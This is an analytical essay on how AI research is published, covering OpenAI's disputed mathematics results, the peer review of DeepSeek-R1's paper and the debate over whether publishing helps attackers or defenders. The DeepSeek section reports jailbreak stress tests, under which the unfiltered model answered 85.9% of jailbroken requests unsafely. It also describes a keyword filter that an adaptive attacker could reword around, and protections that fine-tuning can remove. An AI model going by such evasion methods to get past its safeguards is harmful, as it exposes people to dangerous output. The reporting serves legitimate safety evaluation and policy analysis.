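OpenAI's mathematical results are a detailed example of selective publication. The company's staff had already made one mistaken claim in October 2025, when they said on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

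OpenAI's later claims were much stronger. In May 2026 it shared an AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and shown that a singularity can form. It described the result to reporters on a call before it published the proof, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

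Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems and had posted preprints with proofs that a computer could check. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from their work, and whether private material in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had contributed. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge from the list of authors because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported these allegations and OpenAI's statement that it had not accessed either researcher's user data.

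Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Hearing that a rival has succeeded helps because it suggests that the problem is within reach, but it is very different from reading the rival's notes. OpenAI has the prompts and logs that might show which happened. Peer review would probably not have settled the question, since referees judge the proof and do not normally inspect a company's logs.

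The dispute may make academics more secretive too. Buckmaster said that some early-career mathematicians now fear they unknowingly contributed to OpenAI's results by using AI tools. He suggested that they may talk less openly about their research in future, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It also released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and rules for revising and citing the papers. An average result took the equivalent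 of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts, although its outside advisers had recommended doing both. The advisers were a new panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model received. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of.

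OpenAI also held back the details of its failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that OpenAI should list the thousands of problems the model could not solve. Readers know roughly how many problems OpenAI tried, but a list would show them which kinds of mathematics the model is bad at. They cannot calculate a success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000, because OpenAI chose what to publish and one group of results may answer several problems.

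OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished academic papers, and warned that some might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that had no such check.

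OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error in one of them that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more to fix proofs, hypotheses and citations. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* takes these figures from Retraction Watch, a publication that tracks withdrawn papers. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the 722, but the share with errors could be higher because few people had yet read the rest.

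Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal version matches the written paper. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the mismatch as unlikely to be fatal. But a mathematician who read only the paper would have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

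Readers disagreed about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that those he looked at cited other authors better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. An editor could have sent such a paper back for rewriting, but OpenAI published everything at once and left readers to make sense of the unclear writing themselves.

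There is a good case for releasing the manuscripts anyway. Waiting for journals to review 722 papers could have taken years, during which other mathematicians would have spent time on problems OpenAI had already solved. The company had also drawn criticism in September for claiming more than 100 solutions without naming the problems. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the release marked a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

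The Association for Human Mathematics took the opposite view and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its opposition was predictable, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The advisory group's objection is harder to dismiss because OpenAI had sought its advice. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports that the group had recommended that AI companies not use their internal models on advanced mathematical problems at all, because it feared a two-tier system in which companies with private models outpace everyone else. Publishing the answers does little to prevent this, because outsiders still cannot use the model that found them.

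### Early access for chosen experts

On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results and tried three ways of sharing them. It posted a mathematics result about waves for anyone to study. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and asked a group to explain the disproof, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis. The physics results went only to a committee of five physicists under David Gross. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI would claim no academic credit for its models' discoveries. Members of the groups would get credit for the explanations they wrote, and would make sure that earlier researchers were credited.

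The physics results concerned Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind the standard account of three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium problems asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved the soundness part, along with results about related theories. Outsiders received the evidence in stages:

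| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | The model produced a Yang–Mills proof | Nothing |
| 16 October | OpenAI finished the Lean version | Nothing |
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the results | The announcement |
| Around 10 November | The committee declared itself satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof | About a million lines of Lean code and the committee's assessment |
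| About a month after the announcement | The committee released the remaining material | The 1,147-page written proof, the related results and partial assessments of them |

OpenAI attributed its own delay to the length and complexity of the work. The committee said it had not expected or asked for the material, and thought it was responsible for checking such an important claim before passing it on. This position is reasonable, since the proof was so long that the committee did not claim to understand it fully even after approving it. The October manuscripts had also just shown how much work a company can create for others by releasing unchecked papers.

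But OpenAI had already publicised the claim, and the committee's argument would have justified delaying that announcement as well as the proof. A reader commenting on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department, compared announcing the claim without the proof to a preprint server posting only the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), an earlier post on the blog, noted that the advisory group had called for immediate release.

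The delay mattered because people disagreed about what OpenAI had proved. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee judged the model to have solved the first part of the Millennium problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official statement explicitly excludes this weaker kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Lean cannot resolve that disagreement, because the dispute is about whether the theorem is the one the problem asks for.

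The claims about related theories went unexamined for longer. For the first month, physicists had only OpenAI's description of the work, which called one result a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. When the material appeared, the Columbia blogger objected that it contained no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why particles have mass. He is a hostile critic who had called the work slop before seeing it, but other physicists can check this objection against the text.

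## What did peer review change in a large language model's paper?

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the weights on 20 January 2025 and submitted a paper to *Nature* on 14 February. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was published on 17 September, 215 days after submission and 240 days after the model's release. By comparison, NeurIPS usually gives authors a decision a little over four months after its submission deadline.

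Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to undergo peer review. That is true for journals, at least among general-purpose models, but NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, published OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in its 2020 proceedings.

Eight referees examined the R1 paper, and *Nature* published their reviews with it. Readers can also see what changed by comparing the final version with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint the company posted in January. The researchers may have made some of the changes on their own initiative.

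### The method

DeepSeek began with a base model, which had learned from a huge body of text but had no special training in reasoning. It gave this model questions with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right, a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer 0. The training program then compared each score with the others in the group:

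*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of one answer, and *A*ᵢ sets how much the program makes similar answers more likely or, if it is negative, less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

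This produced an experimental model, R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 using worked examples and further training.

The preprint had already explained this method and included a section on unsuccessful attempts, so the referees did not have to press a secretive company for the main idea. Guo and colleagues added settings that others would need to repeat the work, such as the learning rate and the exact number of training steps. The published paper also reports a higher AIME score for R1-Zero than the preprint's 71.0%, while R1's score stayed at 79.8%. The increase may reflect longer training, since the published paper describes a jump in performance at step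 8,200 of 10,400.

### Test questions in the training data

The referees asked whether R1 had seen the test questions during training. In the paper's supplement, the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) explains that it removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the base model's data. For the later stages of training, the team took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023.

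This filter misses reworded questions. The team acknowledges this and accepts that tests released before 2024 may be contaminated. The 2024 AIME may be contaminated too, because it took place early that year and the base model's data ran to July 2024.

The 2025 AIME provides better evidence because students sat it in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1's weights. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, or about 75%. At its 2024 success rate, it would have solved less than one problem more, so memorised answers probably explain little of the earlier score. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 12.0 of the 15 problems, and its older GPT-4o solved only 2.0.

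This is one of the clearest benefits of the review. Readers of the preprint could not tell how much of R1's mathematical ability came from memorization, and the published paper gives a reasonable answer.

### Where the data came from

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. They acknowledged that the base model's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said they had not deliberately added any.

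The DeepSeek-AI Team also reports an experiment that bears on the allegation. It applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, so the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After the training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The method can therefore work without copied reasoning, but the experiment does not establish how DeepSeek trained R1.

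Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the company's rebuttal was as convincing as a rebuttal in any publication could be. Stronger proof would have required someone to inspect the training data and records.

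The supplement describes the data in more detail. For the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions, along with a set of more general ones. It also trained R1 on about 800,000 worked examples. But it published only samples of this data, and the code it released runs the model rather than training it. Other groups can try the method on their own models but cannot reproduce R1 exactly.

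### The cost of training

The supplement also gave the first public figure for R1's training cost, $294,000. The team multiplied 147,000 hours of processor time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours, R1 for 41,000, and preparing worked examples for the other 5,000.

Scientific American's subheading says that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, but the article explains that DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model. The $294,000 figure also excludes salaries and earlier experiments on smaller models. It is a useful estimate of the cost of repeating the final training runs with a suitable base model, but it greatly understates the cost of building such a model from scratch.

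### Human-like language

DeepSeek also toned down language that described the model as if it were a person. In the preprint, it wrote that reinforcement learning could "unlock new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". In the published paper, it changed this to "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" (large language models). The edits were modest, and DeepSeek kept its description of an "aha moment" in training and its praise for the "power and beauty" of the method.

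The evidence for the "aha moment" improved more than the paper's language did. The preprint gave one example, a solution in which the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait". For the supplement, three people chose ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "verify", and the team counted how often the model used them throughout training. Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became much more common after step 8,000.

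The DeepSeek-AI Team also explains that it deliberately gave R1 a conversational, first-person style because users find it more engaging. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning to sound more natural, and another model imitated their examples. The team warns that the style may make users trust the model too much, and that it is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

### The safety report

The preprint's table of contents lists no section on safety. The published paper has a short statement on ethics and safety, and its supplement contains a safety report of about 11 pages. The report uses test results the team collected in April 2025, so DeepSeek did at least part of this work after submitting the paper and months after releasing the model.

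DeepSeek tested both the model alone, which anyone can download, and its own online service, which adds a filter. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another of the company's models, DeepSeek-V3, with a list of 11 safety standards. The service can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a violation.

The team wrote 560 questions in Chinese, covering 28 subjects such as discrimination, drugs and privacy, and translated them into English. To test how the models would respond to deliberate manipulation, it combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample.

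| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers after a jailbreak | Refusals after a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

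Without the filter, R1 gave the highest proportion of unsafe answers to both kinds of question. The filter greatly reduced unsafe answers, mainly by refusing most of the jailbroken requests.

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's inherent safety is "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's. Results on the plain questions roughly support this, as does a separate test in 50 languages, on which R1 alone scored 74.2% for safety and GPT-4o 75.2%. But on HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 alone scored 35.0% and GPT-4o scored 72.7%. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are less worrying than requests for weapons.

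The jailbreak results are much harder to reconcile with the word "moderate". Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the results for the other companies' models include any filters that those companies use. But the unfiltered result matters more for the safety of an open-weight release. Although DeepSeek published the instructions for its filter and recommends that other developers build something similar, someone who downloads R1 to misuse it will not add a filter.

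The DeepSeek-AI Team also writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal activity. This is true only of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%. The sentence appears in the final supplement, which *Nature* publishes unedited, although the table beside it includes the 28.9% figure.

Guo and colleagues admit two further risks. A jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, and its reasoning ability could make the plans more practical. People with the weights could also remove the model's protections through further training. The safety report does not test how much training that would take. It counts unsafe answers but does not measure how much they would help someone cause harm.

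### *Nature*'s case for submitting models

In *Bring us your LLMs*, an editorial published with the R1 paper, *Nature* urged other companies to submit their models for review. A company reporting on its own model can choose flattering tests, but referees can ask awkward questions. The R1 paper is good evidence for this, because its preprint lacked the 2025 exam results and the jailbreak figures.

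Companies may object that review would expose their trade secrets. In response, *Nature* pointed to Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google. The journal published a paper on it in 2023 even though Google kept the weights private. Referees can ask for evidence that a model performs as claimed without asking the company to release the model.

Med-PaLM is a weaker precedent for a company's flagship product. It was a specialised research system, and its paper mostly reported how well it answered medical questions. A paper on a leading general-purpose model would have to explain much more about its training to be as informative, and rivals would most like to copy those details. Companies can also seek outside criticism without a journal, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025.

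Tunstall's argument is about safety rather than scientific credit. He told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks if companies don't share much of the process publicly. This is a strong reason to want the information, but DeepSeek could have published the same safety report in January without a journal.

### Criticisms of the published paper

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* summarises the objections that an AI governance researcher raised in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The first objection is that DeepSeek still revealed too little about its data. The supplement gives quantities but little information about how the company collected the material, what biases it contains or whether copyright covers it. It does name a few sources, including the programming sites Codeforces (5,151 problems) and AtCoder (2,504). But the objection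 holds for the base model, which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that DeepSeek describes only as web pages and e-books.

The researcher also objects that the safety tests were static, whereas real attackers adapt. DeepSeek tried thousands of jailbreaks, but it wrote them in advance and paired them with questions at random. This limitation matters most for the filtered service, where an attacker who sees a refusal can reword the request until the filter misses it. The 4.3% figure may therefore understate the risk. The model alone did so badly against fixed jailbreaks that an adaptive test probably wouldn't make the result much worse.

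A third complaint is that the paper never discusses who is responsible when R1 produces something harmful. Courts and legislators will decide most of that, and discussing it is a lot to ask of a paper on training methods. Still, DeepSeek's advice to add a filter leaves filtering to whoever runs the model, and nobody can make all of them do it.

The same researcher recommends standard documentation for datasets, ethics reviews by people from several disciplines, and independent audits. A journal could make the documentation a condition of publication. An audit would require the company to open its data and systems to outsiders, which is far more than *Nature* asked of DeepSeek.

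### Releasing the model before or after review

People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the day the paper appeared, and a rejection from *Nature* would not have taken those copies out of use. DeepSeek had also released an updated version of R1 in May 2025 and a newer model, V3.1, in August, so the published safety results describe a model that the company had already replaced.

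When Google DeepMind submitted its AlphaFold 3 paper to *Nature*, it had not yet released the program, a version of its protein software that also handles other molecules. The journal could therefore have required the code as a condition of publication. Instead, in May 2024 it published the paper with only pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run. Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a website that limited the number of predictions per day.

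More than 1,000 people signed an open letter protesting that scientists could not properly test the program or build on it. *Nature* defended its decision partly by arguing that journals should work with private companies, which often do not publish their research at all. Within days, Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 for non-commercial use, and offered the weights to academics on request. The editors had not insisted on the release, and the timing suggests that readers' criticism led to it.

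An editor who sets strict conditions risks losing the paper, because a company can announce its work on its own website. Academics need publications for their careers, but DeepSeek and Google DeepMind already had the world's attention. DeepSeek accepted a good deal of scrutiny anyway, which made its paper much more informative. But the public didn't learn how easy the downloadable model is to jailbreak until almost eight months after its release.

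## Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders more?

Published research can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people trying to prevent the misuse. For example, the jailbreak results in the R1 paper could show people running the model that it needed a filter, and could show people planning to misuse it how rarely the downloadable version refuses. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide which effect is larger. They argue that disclosing a software bug often favours defenders, but tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more so than in computer security.

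Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate that had borrowed heavily from computer security. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, researchers who favoured full release said that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders have to understand an attack to prepare for it. Both points are often right about software bugs, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same is true of AI.

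### What attackers gain

Publication makes little difference if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A government running a disinformation campaign may well employ people who can do the research, but most fraudsters do not. Their framework therefore covers all the likely attackers, including those with little talent or computing power. The debate over open-weight models involves a similar comparison. Tech Brew (2024) describes a paper in *Science* on these models' "marginal risk", the risk they add beyond that of closed models.

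Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky paper by saying another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it. They think each researcher should ask what decision he or she would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a conference or a funder, which can set policy for many people. It is harder on a single researcher, who may hold back a result and see a rival publish it a month later, with no benefit to security.

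To use published research, attackers must find it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. A paper on training a large model is of little use to someone without the hardware, but almost anyone can run a finished program that exploits a bug. Defensive research can also help attackers, since a description of a detection system may suggest how to evade it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about tools that find software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders can use.

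Publishing a result most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A new scientific idea mainly helps expert groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

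### What defenders gain

A paper can give defenders a technical insight or alert them to a danger. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one attackers will find, but much less so when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology. Defenders may also have found the result on their own. Facebook, for instance, employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on preventing misuse of its platform, so it may have learned less from publication than a small group of fraudsters did.

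Publishing an attack can alert defenders, but somebody still has to develop a fix. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks more than papers on defences. If that is right, publishing an attack may inspire more attacks before it leads to a fix. The paper also considers the counterargument that attack research deserves more attention while researchers still don't understand the main threats. This is convincing for a new kind of system, but less so where the threats are already familiar.

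The remaining factors are whether an effective fix exists and how quickly it can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields:

| Published knowledge | Available fix | How the fix spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks, that removes the bug completely | Automatic updates, or a single change to a website |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment, but none for some viruses | Health services have to reach people individually |
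| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the whole master-key system | Somebody has to change the locks in each building |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | There is nothing to distribute |

Disclosing software bugs makes sense partly because bugs are plentiful and easier to find than new scientific results, so attackers have a good chance of finding them anyway. Patches also work well, and vendors can distribute them quickly. Even so, the case for telling the public is strongest after the vendor has had time to write the patch.

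Defenders often have no fix for a biological threat. If nobody can make a vaccine or treatment in a reasonable time, a paper on producing a virus gives defenders little to act on. Publication is easier to justify when a treatment could be made soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but a single study is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

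The lock example comes from a real case in 2003, when a researcher with a background in computer security published the master-key method and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed a custom that suits software, where a patch can reach millions of machines, but locks can't be updated that way. Publishing nuclear research favors attackers even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

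### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year against a certain type of target and 10% succeed, causing 10 harms. A paper describing the attack raises the number of attempts to 150. It also allows defenders to develop a fix that halves the success rate wherever somebody installs it. If *f* is the share of targets with the fix, the average success rate is 0.10 × (1 − *f*) + 0.05 × *f*, or 0.10 − 0.05*f*. The yearly total is then:

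harms after publication = 150 × (0.10 − 0.05*f*)

Publication raises the total from 10 harms to 15 if nobody installs the fix, and lowers it to 7.5 if everybody does. It reduces harm only if more than two thirds of people install the fix.

This threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Share of targets that must have the fix |
|---|---|
| No change | More than 67% |
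| Attackers would mostly have found the method anyway, so attempts rise only to 110 | More than 18% |
| The fix blocks every attack | More than 33% |
| The fix cuts the success rate by only a quarter | Even 100% is not enough |
| Attempts double to 200 | Even 100% is not enough |

The formula leaves out timing. If *f* rises steadily from 0 to 100% during the first year while attempts stay at 150, there will be 11.25 harms that year and 7.5 in each later year. Publication therefore causes 1.25 extra harms in the first year and prevents 2.5 each year after that. Sharing the details with defenders before publishing them can prevent much of the extra harm in the first year.

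It also assumes that attackers choose targets at random. If two thirds of the targets have the fix but attackers can identify the rest, they can direct all 150 attempts at those and cause 15 harms. And the formula counts every harm equally, although one successful attack might steal a password and another might kill thousands of people.

The calculation attributes both the defenders' fix and the attackers' greater success to the paper, but either might have happened without it, so the calculation may overstate both the benefit and the harm of publication. It also excludes benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude them too, but accept that these benefits could justify publishing a paper that increases misuse.

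### When AI finds the bugs

Fixes can arrive slowly after vulnerabilities are found. In April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations began Project Glasswing, using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that by 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

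Anthropic says the figure is low because many reports were recent, its count probably missed some patches, and the maintainers were overloaded. A serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

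After five months, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings from the project, or 0.8% of the total. Maintainers had received another 2,096 that nobody had confirmed as fixed. The 0.8% understates progress because most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Of those that had, about 9% were confirmed as fixed.

These figures count patches written, whereas *f* in the worked example is the share of targets with the patch installed. If a bug has no patch, *f* is zero. Publishing the details of all 530 bugs in May would probably have helped attackers more than defenders, even though disclosure usually works better in software than in other fields.

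The industry's convention is to disclose a bug 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. That may be too short for defenders to keep up when an AI model can find thousands of bugs at once. But Anthropic expects other companies to develop equally capable models soon, and attackers could use them to find the same bugs, so secrecy is likely to protect defenders for less time than it used to.

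Withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking the claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the patching data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. The public release of *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of how well AI agents handle vulnerabilities, contains anonymised results but leaves out the private targets and the instructions for exploiting them. The researchers acknowledge that this limits others' ability to rerun the experiments.

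### Where AI research falls

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favour attackers mainly because AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they describe, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful, nearly universal and cannot be fixed with a software patch. Telling the public to be suspicious may also make people stop believing things that are true.

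Automatic detection might help, but attackers can adapt to it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to help develop defences. When they used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Attackers with a copy of a detector could filter their own output in the same way. Detecting fake voices could also require telephone companies to monitor calls, and some genuine callers would trigger false alarms.

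This argument applies best to impersonation and disinformation. If a model finds software bugs, defenders can still patch them, although they may struggle with the volume. If a model helps design a virus, the lack of a vaccine matters more than anything about the model. The type of target is therefore a better guide to whether publication helps attackers or defenders than the fact that the research is about AI.

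Whether publishing a jailbreak helps attackers or defenders more can also depend on how the company released the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can respond by changing its filters for every user at once. With an open-weight model such as R1, the company can't change the filters on copies that other people run.

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and they reason from a few cases rather than measuring harm. Other researchers view openness more favourably. Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn’t improve security* summarises the *Science* paper on marginal risk by a group including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They conclude that restricting access to models' inner workings is likely to do more harm than good, partly because it would prevent engineers from improving and adapting the models. The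 two conclusions are compatible, since Narayanan and his colleagues count benefits to innovation that Shevlane and Dafoe leave out.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom studied harmful knowledge more generally. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories are particularly relevant to deciding what to leave out of a paper:

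- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details. Learning that a nuclear bomb is possible would encourage a capable group to work out how to build one.
- An **attention hazard** comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has many options to search through, and a list of a country's worst weaknesses shortens the search.

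Removing the data or code from a paper reduces the risk that attackers will use them, but the paper may still draw attention to what is possible. OpenAI says news of a rival's success was enough to prompt its own work on the Millennium problems. Attention hazards also weaken the common defence that a paper contains only public information, because collecting and ranking that information can help an attacker.

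Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. An attacker who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom catalogues possible harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so his categories are useful for checking a particular paper but don't make a general case for secrecy.

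### Openness and concentrated power

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn that less openness could leave a few wealthy research groups and nations with disproportionate control over AI. People concerned about AI safety have long disagreed about this danger. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of a small group creating highly capable AI and determining its values.

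The Windows on Theory blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opposes restricting advanced AI to a "blessed few" but accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* goes further, arguing for openness by default even for the most capable models. That default is harder to defend when a release can't be reversed, because developers may measure a risk only after people have downloaded the weights.

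Publishing research may also spread power less than its supporters hope. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), agrees that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power and data. This looks realistic, since universities already lack the hardware to train leading models.

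Bostrom also describes a case in which hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing. Openness could then help a small group overtake everyone else, because the group would need to add only that idea to shared knowledge. Whether openness spreads control therefore depends on which is scarcer, computing power or ideas.

### Openness and the race between developers

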